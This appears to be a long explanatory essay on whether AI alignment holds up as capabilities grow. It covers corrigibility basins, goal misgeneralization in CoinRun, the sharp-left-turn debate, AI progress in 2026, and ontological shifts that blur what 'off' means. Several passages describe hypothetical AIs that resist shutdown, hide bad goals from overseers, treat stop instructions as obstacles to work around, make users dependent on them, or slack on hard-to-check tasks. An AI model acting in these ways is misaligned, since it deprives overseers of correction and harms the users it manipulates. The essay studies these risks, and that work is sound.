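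Suppose an AI's training data happened to contain a false pattern, so the AI expects the answer to any logarithm problem to start with the digit 2, though it otherwise calculates logarithms correctly. One day it uses a logarithm in a model of a suspension bridge in a storm, and the model gives absurd results. The AI looks for the error, traces it to the logarithm, and recalculates without trusting its first instinct, all without anyone else noticing the flaw for it. As long as the AI is trying to achieve something, it will learn from its own failures where its skills are lacking.

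Suppose developers try to train an AI to be nice, but the data slightly favours flattering the raters. The AI ends up wanting to do things that seem nice and also, when it can, to make people psychologically dependent on it. If it notices this second desire, it has no failure to learn from, because making people dependent gets it what it wants. It might drop the desire, but it might equally drop the niceness or merge the two into a new trait. It will choose based on its present desires. In Bushnaq's terms, it corrects itself toward a fixed point of its current goals, which may not be what its developers want.

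Skill has its own basin of attraction, because an AI trying to do anything at all has a reason to fix flaws that get in its way. Bushnaq notes that this fails if a flaw is so large that the AI can't think clearly enough to see what is going wrong. Within that limit, the AI corrects its skills whatever its attitude to its makers, whereas in Christiano's basin, flaws in alignment are corrected only if the AI wants correction or people impose it.

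Training has a similar asymmetry. If developers meant to teach an AI weather records and fed it Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it would do worse on the weather but would still learn a lot. Almost any data makes an AI more capable, so developers needn't be precise. Goals require more precision, and Bushnaq thinks training will often favour the wrong ones, not just leave them open. An AI with something like human empathy might spend some of its effort considering whether solving ten million calculus problems is the best way to help anyone, and it would score slightly lower than an AI that cared only about calculus. An aligned AI might also lose points by declining to tell raters what they most want to hear. If he is right, developers who select the highest scorer can select against alignment even when the AI's situation doesn't change, and the AI may start outside Christiano's basin.

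### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration that an AI can keep its skills in a new situation but pursue an unintended goal comes from the video game CoinRun. A character runs and jumps past monsters and other hazards to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels like these and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

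Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They distinguished it from the more familiar failure in which an agent stops performing competently. In a second game, agents earned reward only by opening chests with keys. In training, chests outnumbered keys, so picking up another key always helped. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use.

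More training on levels with the coin at the wall couldn't have fixed this. Suppose training compares two hypotheses about what earns the reward, reaching the coin or reaching the end wall, and the wall starts out three times as likely because it is easier to see. If the coin is always at the wall, both hypotheses predict the same reward on every level. The odds are still 3 to 1 in favor of the wall after a million levels, though every level has helped distinguish good jumping from bad. Now suppose that 2% of levels have the coin somewhere else, and that each of these halves the odds on the wall. A thousand levels would include 20 such levels, which would bring the odds down to about 3 to a million. Neural networks don't learn exactly this way, but Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in as few as 2% of training levels made the agents much better at getting it.

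*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) improved on this remedy for cases where informative levels are rare. In small maze-like worlds, agents trained on randomly drawn levels still learned the wrong goal. Agents did better when the training method selected levels on which they fell furthest short of the best possible score, because those are the levels where pursuing the wrong goal lowers the score most. The methods did not always work, but the paper proves that an agent that truly minimized its worst shortfall could not misgeneralize in this way.

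These experiments support the claim that training can fix an AI's skills while leaving its goal open. They also show that developers can fix the goal too if they know which two goals they have failed to separate. This is obvious in CoinRun, but much less so in a large model that has learned from most of the text on the internet. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently elsewhere. It concludes that standard testing is not enough to establish that a widely deployed general system is safe.

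CoinRun is also a poor stand-in for a modern AI in one respect, because its agents had no concept of anyone wanting them to get the coin. A language model can accurately represent what its developers intended, which may help a great deal or not at all, depending on whether the model is motivated to act as they intended.

### Where the world gives no answer

The world does not correct every false belief. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse: An opinionated review* gave religion as an example. Religions contradict each other, so many people must be wrong, yet the best predictor of a person's religion is the one they were born into. False beliefs can also go uncorrected in much of philosophy and in forecasts about the next century.

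AI models have the same weakness. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports that models of the now-superseded Claude Opus 4.6 generation barely seemed to try on tasks that were very hard to check, particularly conceptual work and writing. It would be more accurate to say that capabilities generalize where results are easy to see.

This is little comfort, because hacking, engineering and making money all give quick and clear results. So does persuasion, since the other person either agrees or doesn't. But there is no such feedback on whether agreeing was good for them. An AI whose skills had grown only where feedback was plentiful could be very good at changing people's minds and poor at judging when it should. Bushnaq's argument would fully apply to such an AI.

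### Correction by people

The claim that nothing outside an AI corrects its goals is harder to defend, because developers correct them all the time. They reward a model for answers that people prefer and penalize it for lying, and these rewards change the model in the same way as any others. The feedback can also become finer as the model improves. A model that has learned never to lie will do badly in the rare case where a lie would save a life, and so it learns the exception. On this view, training pushes a model that has learned half of what people value to learn the rest.

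Yudkowsky answers that ratings don't reliably measure alignment, because an AI can earn a high rating either by doing what people want or by misleading them. *AGI Ruin* adds that raters' mistakes are systematic. If people consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, an AI that learns perfectly from their ratings will learn that preference too. Feedback on goals therefore corrects the AI toward what raters reward, while feedback from the physical world, such as a bridge falling down, doesn't have the raters' biases.

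People also correct an AI outside training, by complaining, switching to a competitor or shutting it down, so an AI with bad goals can face consequences for them. But people can correct only the goals they detect, and the threat of correction gives the AI a reason to hide its bad goals.

I don't think the claim survives in its strong form, and it doesn't need to. 

Human feedback does shape what an AI wants, and its pull on goals doesn't have to be as strong as the pull on beliefs. In the previous section's misalignment model, it only had to outpace drift. But correcting goals depends on people, so it stops where people can no longer judge what the AI is doing, and that part of the claim still stands. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* accordingly describes the task as ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that developers can trust them in situations nobody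 can check. According to the paper, people could still judge the models of its time, since they could understand the models' work by reading through it.

### Millidge's reply

The researcher Beren Millidge argued the reverse of this claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He started from a machine-learning paper's passing conjecture that a reward model usually generalizes better than the AI it trains. A reward model is a network that learns from human ratings to score an AI's outputs, and developers then train the AI to get high scores. Millidge reasoned that if judging does generalize better than acting, an AI's sense of what is good should generalize further than its ability to bring it about.

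He gives several reasons to expect this. Reward models work well even though they are often very small, sometimes a single layer on top of a large network, and nobody puts much effort into them. Language models learn a good deal about human values from reading, since people love to discuss their values. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, and notice when they don't get it, long before they can do much about it. A judge can also assume the worst when it is unsure whether a situation is good, whereas an agent that has to get something done must explore in just the right way.

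These are good reasons to think that a capable AI will recognize what people want. Christiano's claim that an AI gets better at predicting its overseer as it gets smarter supports the same conclusion, which Soares would not dispute. In 2022 he expected AI systems to answer moral questions as well as any other kind, and said he would not be reassured when they did.

But some of these reasons are weaker than they look. Judging a plan can be easier than inventing it and still be too hard, because a plan can't be checked line by line against fixed rules as a proof can, and its effects depend on a world that nobody fully understands. Caution helps only if the judge's uncertainty is high where its judgments are unreliable, and a reward model that has learned its raters' systematic mistakes will be confidently wrong. Millidge also holds that very few human problems come from mistaking bad situations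 for good ones, but Wei Dai's examples of ideologies, flattering advisers and persuasive messages suggest that such problems are more common than that.

The larger difficulty is that the reward model and the agent are different systems. Developers typically use the reward model only during training, so the deployed AI acts on whatever dispositions it picked up while being trained to score well. Even if the reward model judges outputs very well, the AI may not share its standards. Millidge writes that he does not fully understand how values get into an agent of this kind. He also accepts that an AI can find outputs that the reward model scores wrongly if developers train the AI hard against it and the AI is much more powerful, as it usually is. This is a serious concession because a capability gain in the AI without a matching gain in the reward model widens the gap between them.

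### Restraints and what the AI wants

Yudkowsky's arithmetic comparison is persuasive if accepting shutdown is an exception to everything else the AI is trying to do. Christiano's act-based agent has no such exception, because it turns off for the same reason that it does everything else. Better reasoning therefore leads this agent more reliably to the conclusion that it should turn off when told to.

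So the incentive to resist depends on what the AI cares about. It is strong in an AI with a long-term goal of its own, since such an AI loses something if people stop it. OpenMind's system was like this, because the staff had trained it to pursue an objective and then added acceptance of shutdown as a separate habit. The incentive may be missing in a narrow tool, such as a program that simulates physics or designs chips and has no plans for the future.

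Christiano's argument doesn't rule out that training an agent to be persistent could make it less willing to accept correction. Developers want AI agents to finish long and difficult tasks, and an agent that does this well expects obstacles and finds ways around them. An instruction to stop is an obstacle to finishing the task, so the agent could learn to work around it, unless its training also teaches it to treat its overseer's objections differently from a crashed server or a missing file.

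### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Once we allow for this, the disagreement is narrower than the slogan suggests. Bushnaq's AI could not correct its desire to make people dependent because it had nothing outside itself to compare the desire with. An AI in the basin wants to match its overseer, which gives it the outside reference that, according to the argument, goals lack. Its overseer's preferences are facts about the world, and it can be wrong about them just as it can be wrong about logarithms. If it makes users dependent and the overseer is dismayed, it has failed by its own standards and has a reason to look for the flaw.

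Bushnaq considers this reply and agrees that a model could come to want to value whatever its trainers want it to value. But he points out that this is itself a desire, and somebody first has to instill it in the AI cleanly enough that it dominates the AI's decisions. Christiano's argument starts from an AI that already has this desire, which does not arise from general competence alone.

How dominant the desire has to be may change as the AI becomes more capable. Take an AI that gives weight *w* to matching its overseer and the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, to making users dependent. If it removed its desire for dependence, it would match its overseer better by an amount *g* and give up an amount *l* of dependence. It will remove the desire only if

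*w*·*g* > (1 − *w*)·*l*, which means *w* > *l*/(*g* + *l*)

Suppose that *g* and *l* both start at 1. Any AI with *w* above 0.5 will then correct itself, including one with *w* at 0.8. A capability gain then lets that AI make nine times as many people dependent, so *l* rises to 9. If *g* also rises to 9, because the overseer minds nine times as much, the threshold stays at 0.5. If *g* rises only to 3, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the AI still corrects itself. If *g* stays at 1, perhaps because the overseer hasn't noticed the extra users, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the AI keeps its flaw. Its values haven't changed, but the edge of its basin has moved past it because the capability gain raised the stakes for one desire and not for the other. An agent of exactly the kind Christiano describes would not weigh the two desires at all, but a partly trained AI might.

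A more basic problem is how developers could tell that they had instilled the right desire. When they train on ratings, an AI that wants what its overseer wants will behave just like a reward-seeking AI, which acts to please whatever grades it, in every case that the overseer judges correctly. This is CoinRun again, with the overseer's wishes as the coin and the high rating as the wall. To tell the two AIs apart, developers need cases in which the overseer would mistakenly approve of something that the overseer does not want. They could create some by withholding a fact from the raters, letting the AI see it, and rewarding the AI for reporting it. But this covers only the mistakes that developers can think of, and a more capable AI will find others.

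Knowledge of human wishes does not determine whether an AI stays aligned, because it is equally useful to an AI that wants to match its overseer and to one that seeks reward. The first uses it to find and report its own flaws, while the second uses it to work out what the raters will accept.

Developers might be able to connect an AI's knowledge directly to its motives. Another reader of Byrnes's review argued that goals based on concepts hold up better in new situations than goals based on simple sensations. Hunger and sexual desire have fitted modern life badly, but a thoughtful person's idea of a good future may still apply in circumstances nobody has seen before. The reader suggested taking a concept that a trained AI already has, such as human flourishing, and making it the AI's goal. Developers would then not have to teach the concept through rewards, so alignment would take little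 effort relative to capability. The same reader thought an AI was very unlikely to end up aligned without some deliberate step of this kind.

Byrnes thinks the dispute is about whether an AI's motive to be obedient or helpful is robust. He does not deny the optimists' point that an AI with a robust motive can follow it in a very wide range of situations. But he questions whether the motive would last in an AI that keeps learning on its own and repeatedly changes its concepts, its ideas and the options open to it.

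## The sharp left turn: how sudden the gain has to be

Soares uses "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI's capabilities outpace its alignment, as in the OpenMind story. An AI could leave its basin of attraction even during a gain that takes a year, if its flaws take longer than that to repair. So this could happen even if, as critics have often replied, AI progress is smoother than the overnight change the name suggests.

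### Three claims

Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher, and several colleagues broke the idea down into three claims:

- **Capabilities generalize far.** The AI performs well in many domains that nobody trained it for.
- **Earlier alignment techniques fail.** They suited earlier systems, and the new one gets its abilities in a new way or is far more capable.
- **People cannot intervene in time.** They may not notice the change, or they may notice but make too little progress on alignment.

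The sharp left turn threat model has two optional claims about capabilities: that abilities in different domains all take off together, and that they do so in a jump. Either would make the danger worse, but the basic threat requires neither. The AI's capabilities do have to be broad, because nobody is going to train an AI specifically to disempower humanity, so it would have to use skills it had learned for other purposes.

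An AI can leave Christiano's basin under weaker conditions than those of a sharp left turn. A gain in one domain can be enough, as it was for the AI that became able to make nine times as many people dependent on it. The AI can also leave without a jump, as in the fast-target case, where it fell behind a target that moved at a steady speed. Not all alignment techniques have to fail, but the restoring pull must become too weak for the rate of change, and people must fail to compensate in time. For the exit to be a catastrophe, the AI also needs wide-ranging capabilities. Otherwise, developers can fix the fault by restoring an earlier version. Krakovna later said that she thought AI catastrophe in general probably required only a weaker failure of alignment techniques, such as tools that miss deceptive reasoning.

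The earlier misalignment model can show how sudden is too sudden. Suppose again that the edge of the basin is at 0.4 and the correction rate is 1 a month. A capability gain shifts the right behaviour by some total amount, at an even speed, and then the shift stops. An AI that starts with no misalignment stays in its basin only if the shift takes at least this long:

| Total shift in the right behaviour | Shortest time the AI can survive |
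|---|---|
| 0.3 | Survives even an instant shift |
| 0.6 | About 2.8 months |
| 1.2 | About 10 months |
| 2.4 | About 23 months |

Doubling the correction rate halves all these times. In this model, a shift of 0.6 over a weekend takes the AI out of its basin, but so does a gradual shift of 2.4 over twenty months. Smooth AI progress is therefore reassuring only if people also know how far the right behaviour is moving and how quickly they can correct errors.

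### Gains that training does not supply

Krakovna and colleagues also listed ways capabilities might increase rapidly. In most of them, an AI learns or reasons outside the training process, much as human culture developed outside genetic evolution and much faster than it. An AI might write documents for its own later use, or search for the prompts that make it work best. Training might also produce a general method of learning, which would replace the AI's separate tricks for each domain and let it improve much faster.

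A sharp left turn might also happen if developers gave a model permanent memory. Its knowledge might grow until it reached some critical point, with every alignment test before then looking fine. Withholding memory might not prevent this, because a model's outputs change the world and some information about those changes comes back in its later inputs. A model might also come across an explanation of a better way to think, and then do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's worth.

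The mechanism that best fits a jump is gaining a missing skill that had held back many others. Suppose a project needs six skills, and an AI succeeds 95% of the time at five of them but only 5% of the time at the sixth. If these successes are independent, it completes the project about 4% of the time. Raising only the sixth skill to 95% increases that to about 74%. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the missing skill might be situational awareness, an AI's understanding of what it is and how its training and deployment work. The AI could use this understanding in all its plans.

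The source of a gain matters because developers also adjust an AI's goals during training. Soares expects much of the gain to come from outside training, just as much of what modern humans can do comes from textbooks rather than genes. Developers would then have no training step in which to correct the AI as it improved.

He also considers a wide basin around deferring to operators and having little impact on the world, and he agrees that deference is plausibly a much easier target than the whole of human values. But developers would still have to point an AI at that target and keep its behaviour tied to it once capabilities take off. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on simplicity alone. Christiano also relies on his AI wanting to stay correctable and trying to report what it has learned. Some learning outside training might even be easier to oversee, since an AI's notes, if it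 writes them in plain English, are easier to read than its weights.

### The human precedent

When Soares wrote, no AI had gone through a transition like this, so his main precedent was human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes, directly or through relatives. Hunger, sexual desire and other drives led them to do this, although they didn't know what a gene was. Humans eventually came to understand genetic fitness, but they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. Soares sees this as an example of capabilities generalizing when alignment does not.

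Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. In his account, most animals learn throughout their lives, but that learning is lost when they die, and only small changes in the species' genes remain. Humans found a way to pass on some of what they learned through culture, and Pope thinks this caused the leap. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of twenty years. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives into culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

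AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They use most of their computing power to train one large model, and would gain nothing by training and deleting millions of small ones. To reproduce what happened in evolution, Pope says, a developer would have to build an inner learning process whose objective didn't mention human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, an example from which other carmakers can learn little.

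Pope also denies that contraception shows a trained system misapplying its goals in a new environment. Brains learn throughout life, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs of the same design on different data than like one system trained on the savannah and then moved to a city.

Pope's calculation is a good reason not to expect an AI leap as abrupt as the human one, but it may not rule out a left turn. On his account, the human leap began when learning could accumulate outside the slow process of evolution. An AI that retained what it learned while in use could accumulate learning in a similar way, though it would have much less to gain from doing so. Pope also accepts two ways in which AI progress could speed up sharply. AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out training data that gives them new abilities, for example by running a fast cycle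 of biology experiments.

Pope expects alignment techniques to survive both. He listed eight techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent capability advances, and expected no technique to clash catastrophically with any advance. He proposed testing random pairs to see whether the advance weakened the technique. One reader objected that the list contained only gentle techniques and small advances, and that harder alignment problems would need stronger techniques that break more easily. Pope was more worried about AI systems that refine their own training data, because data shapes a model's values more than architecture does, and strange feedback loops could move the model away from values that humans can live with.

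According to Byrnes, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace dispute that humans have abandoned reproduction, pointing out that humans have not gone extinct, that most people still want children, and that our descendants may one day colonize the universe. Byrnes counters that if people really wanted to spread their genes, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. Most countries also now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep their populations steady.

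This dispute can't be settled, because evolution had no intentions for humans to fulfil or betray. Human evolution is also a poor test of Christiano's basin, because humans were never disposed to help natural selection correct them, and natural selection could not have used any reports they made. Their history is relevant to whether goals and behaviour diverge as abilities grow, but hardly at all to what happens to an agent that wants its overseer to correct it.

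### Generating, selecting and accumulating

Byrnes also considers evolution a poor analogy for AI training, but he thinks Pope, who explained how people pass on ideas, left out most of what made humans powerful. Byrnes argues that open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and building new ideas on those. An AI that only generates ideas can still be very useful if people do the rest. Without people, it tends to produce a lot of nonsense, such as the misleading AI-generated pictures that Byrnes says have flooded search results.

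If you lock some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data or bigger brains. DeepMind's program AlphaZero improved at chess in a similar way by playing against itself, but the rules of chess always determined who had won. Proof checkers such as Lean can provide similar feedback in mathematics by confirming that a formal proof is correct, but moral philosophy, military strategy and running a business have no such checker.

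People make progress in these fields anyway, and Byrnes credits what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, hangs together and fits with everything else one knows. It improves with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers. Pope had suggested that an AI would struggle to master a new field without gathering new data from it, but Byrnes thinks that treating data as the bottleneck is "complete nonsense". He says new evidence fuels progress but discernment drives and steers it, because scientists use discernment to decide which evidence to collect and what to make of it. Some scientists get far more out of each measurement than others, and often the data is already in papers that nobody has analysed well.

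This disagreement affects how much warning people would get. If Pope is right, an AI has to do a lot of experiments or training to surpass human knowledge, and people can track that work. If Byrnes is right, it might surpass human knowledge mostly by thinking.

An AI with all three ingredients would cause its own distribution shift, because its discoveries would keep giving it ideas and options that its training never covered. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, its skills would carry over to these new situations, but its goals might not.

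### Ev comes back

Byrnes replaces evolution with Ev, a fictional demigod who creates humans 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to be about as good as possible at passing on their genes, but she can't make them want that directly. So she gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of innate drives. She makes them dislike pain so that they avoid injury, and like sweet things so that they eat sugary food. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave well, and leaves.

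When she returns in 2025, the drives still work as she built them, and people still like sugar and sex. But they also care about the position of Jupiter and explore imaginary landscapes while sitting indoors. They take Ozempic because they don't like the hunger drive she gave them, and hormonal contraceptives because they don't like how she designed their reproductive systems. She ran her tests in Africa competently, but they couldn't cover ice cream, which didn't exist yet.

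The story is a better analogy for AI development than evolution is because Ev, like an AI developer, designs the learning process deliberately. It also makes the sharp left turn the start of a process that keeps producing new shifts. When Ev's other species, such as wasps or trees, surprise her, it is usually because the climate changed or a competitor arrived. Occasionally a species changes its own surroundings, for example by digging holes that alter the soil over many generations. Humans do this faster and more wildly than any other species she has made. Byrnes is confident that if she left for another 100,000 years, she would come back to an even bigger shock. An AI that stays aligned through the first shift therefore still has to get through the rest.

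The turn doesn't have to be sudden, either. Byrnes thinks it will probably be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, and he cynically expects people to waste that time. One of his readers found gradual progress more reassuring. The reader cited philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for pretraining rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so doubling accuracy would take about a million times as much. The reader argued that if each model is only slightly better than the last, its developers can learn from experience and fix what is missing. Byrnes answered that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with roughly the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. He distinguishes this kind of learning from scaling up models and from AI systems doing AI research, which he compares to early humans breeding cleverer children.

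Another reader suggested that the key factor is how much slack a system has between corrections. Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, and people will presumably check on their AI systems more often than that. Byrnes accepted that the problem would go away if AI systems were continuously corrected and always had the same powers and ways of thinking as their supervisors. He doubted that this would last, because an AI that has to explain every new idea to a person would not be very useful as a chief executive.

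### The pace in 2026

AI has autonomously proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture since Byrnes wrote in 2025 that it had not. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported that month. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a specialist who had worked on the problem for years said the proof's construction was completely new.

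General capability has also risen quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 158.6 the following March. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend of about 14 points a year. From March to November the best score rose at a rate of about 23 points a year, although a few models over eight months are not much evidence for a new trend.

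A more dramatic figure comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it to do tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal record of this loss, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the number of equally likely options a model is in effect choosing between used to shrink by about 2% a year and now shrinks by about 14%.

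Capability, however, is not growing seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models became far more capable in that time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning.

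The recent drop in loss may also have an ordinary cause. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. That would be a small real-life case of a missing piece releasing accumulated progress. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has noted that Epoch AI's index and another capability index do not show the same break, and that METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models benefit from producing longer outputs.

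A roughly twofold speedup is easier to defend. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that capabilities there were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR thinks most of the speedup probably comes from AI systems doing AI research. But outsiders cannot check these conclusions properly, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

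The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants with that. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fits this explanation, because progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no change.

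Either way, a doubling could matter a lot for whether the AI stays in the basin. In the misalignment model's slow-target case, doubling the drift takes the AI to the limit of what it can follow, unless people also repair errors faster.

### How much of the triad current agents have

Current models clearly generate ideas, and how well they select good ones depends on the field. In mathematics, Lean or a human expert can verify a finished proof, but neither can identify in advance which of countless constructions is worth trying. A model that finds a new one that works therefore probably has good judgment.

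Outside mathematics, the evidence is weaker. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI capability, which METR's researchers scored. None of the designs was useful to METR's staff, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But within a year the best models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing tests. Discernment seems to be improving in these areas too, though later than in mathematics.

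Accumulation is the ingredient with the least evidence. In 2025 Byrnes said that models could build on their own ideas only within a single context window (the text a model can take in at once) or through further training. The records on Epoch AI's index still come from newly trained models, not from old ones that improved by running longer. People have also supplied much of the improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. People had to collect and filter that data, which is a form of selection and accumulation from outside the model.

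So the gains of 2026 look more like the first of Pope's two routes, in which AI systems help people build better AI systems, and do not amount to the turn that Byrnes predicted. On Pope's route, developers still train each new model and have a chance to correct it before they use it. But this route could come to resemble Byrnes's turn. If AI systems choose the data, design the training and judge the results, then together they generate, select and accumulate, even if no single model learns anything after its release. People might still approve each training run, but without understanding it.

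Byrnes told his sceptical reader that observing models from before the turn cannot settle how well alignment will hold up after it. That would be right if the three ingredients arrived together, but they seem to be arriving one at a time, which would let developers learn something along the way. For example, developers could let an agent work on mathematics for a month, keeping its own notes and building on its own results, and then check whether it still accepts correction as readily as it did on the first day.

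## Ontological shifts: when the agent's concepts change

An ontological shift is a change in the basic concepts an agent uses to describe the world. It can happen even when the world itself stays the same. For example, an agent that spends a month on its own research may produce new concepts as well as new results. Because its developers stated its goals in terms of the old concepts, those goals may no longer refer to anything in the agent's new description of the world.

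The standard example is an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define, because one can count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article *ontology identification* supposes that the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the AI's model, carbon is a basic kind of object with the code number 6, and the goal is to maximize the number of 6s attached to four other 6s. Then the AI learns nuclear physics. Its best model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and nothing with the number 6. A sensible person would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. The article calls this step utility rebinding, but gives no formula for it.

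An AI that couldn't give up its old concepts would behave more strangely. Suppose it can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. The simplest explanation it can find for quantum experiments is that a giant computer made of these atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and it isn't clear what it would do to achieve that.

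Even sensible rebinding leaves borderline cases. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and physics doesn't determine whether it counts as carbon for the purpose of making diamonds. Someone has to decide which parts of the original concept matter. The article compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the parts that make up a human mind and lack others.

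An AI could undergo an ontological shift without discovering new physics, by finding a more efficient way to represent familiar objects. According to the article, this would probably happen much earlier. Any round of training could therefore cause a small shift, and an AI of the type Byrnes describes would go through many.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) was an early attempt to make rebinding precise. It treats the old and new world-models as lists of possible states, with rules for how each action changes the state and what the agent's sensors show. The agent's goal is a utility function that gives each old state a value. To value a new state, the method finds the old state it corresponds to, or a mixture of old states, such as half one and half another, and takes the average of their values.

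To find this correspondence, de Blanc looks for two maps, one from each model to the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same sensor readings. He measures each mismatch with a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and searches for the maps with the smallest total.

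He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor corresponded to the ends of the old one, and the middle square was split between the two old middle squares, with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. The goal was preserved, with the right-hand square worth 1 and every other square worth 0.

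That goal was easy to carry over because the agent can see the end of the corridor. Suppose the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. In the old corridor, that square was both "next to the right-hand end" and "two steps from the left-hand end". The same map gives a value of 1 to the fourth square of the new corridor and 0.496 to the middle one. This suits a programmer who meant the first description, but one who meant the second would have wanted the middle square. De Blanc's map depends only on the structure of the two models, which doesn't include the programmer's reasons.

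The search also found several local optima (maps that no small change would improve), so two agents with identical experience could settle on different translations. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He considered avoiding the problem by defining goals in terms of what the agent senses, since its sensors stay the same, but such goals give the agent a reason to tamper with whatever its sensors measure.

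### What counts as off

The diamond AI ends up with the wrong goal, which an overseer might still notice and repair. But for repair to work, an AI in Christiano's basin has to recognize its overseer and know what counts as shutting down and what would mislead someone. An ontological shift in any of these concepts can weaken the basin's pull back toward alignment.

Formal definitions of corrigibility have this problem too. *Corrigibility Transformation* counts a goal as corrigible if an agent with that goal would choose the same actions even if updates through designated channels were certain to leave its goal unchanged. Such an agent has no reason to block an update or to provoke one. But developers still have to specify what a designated channel is. If it is "messages from the lead engineer", and an AI assistant later drafts and sends most of her messages, the agent needs some way to decide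 whether they still count.

Shutdown shows the problem most clearly. In training, the agent runs as a single process on one machine, and "off" means that the process has stopped. Later the agent comes to understand that copies of it can run elsewhere. Where it used to distinguish two states, it now distinguishes four:

| This process | A copy elsewhere | Off, if "off" means "this process has stopped"? | Off, if "off" means "nothing is running"? |
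|---|---|---|---|
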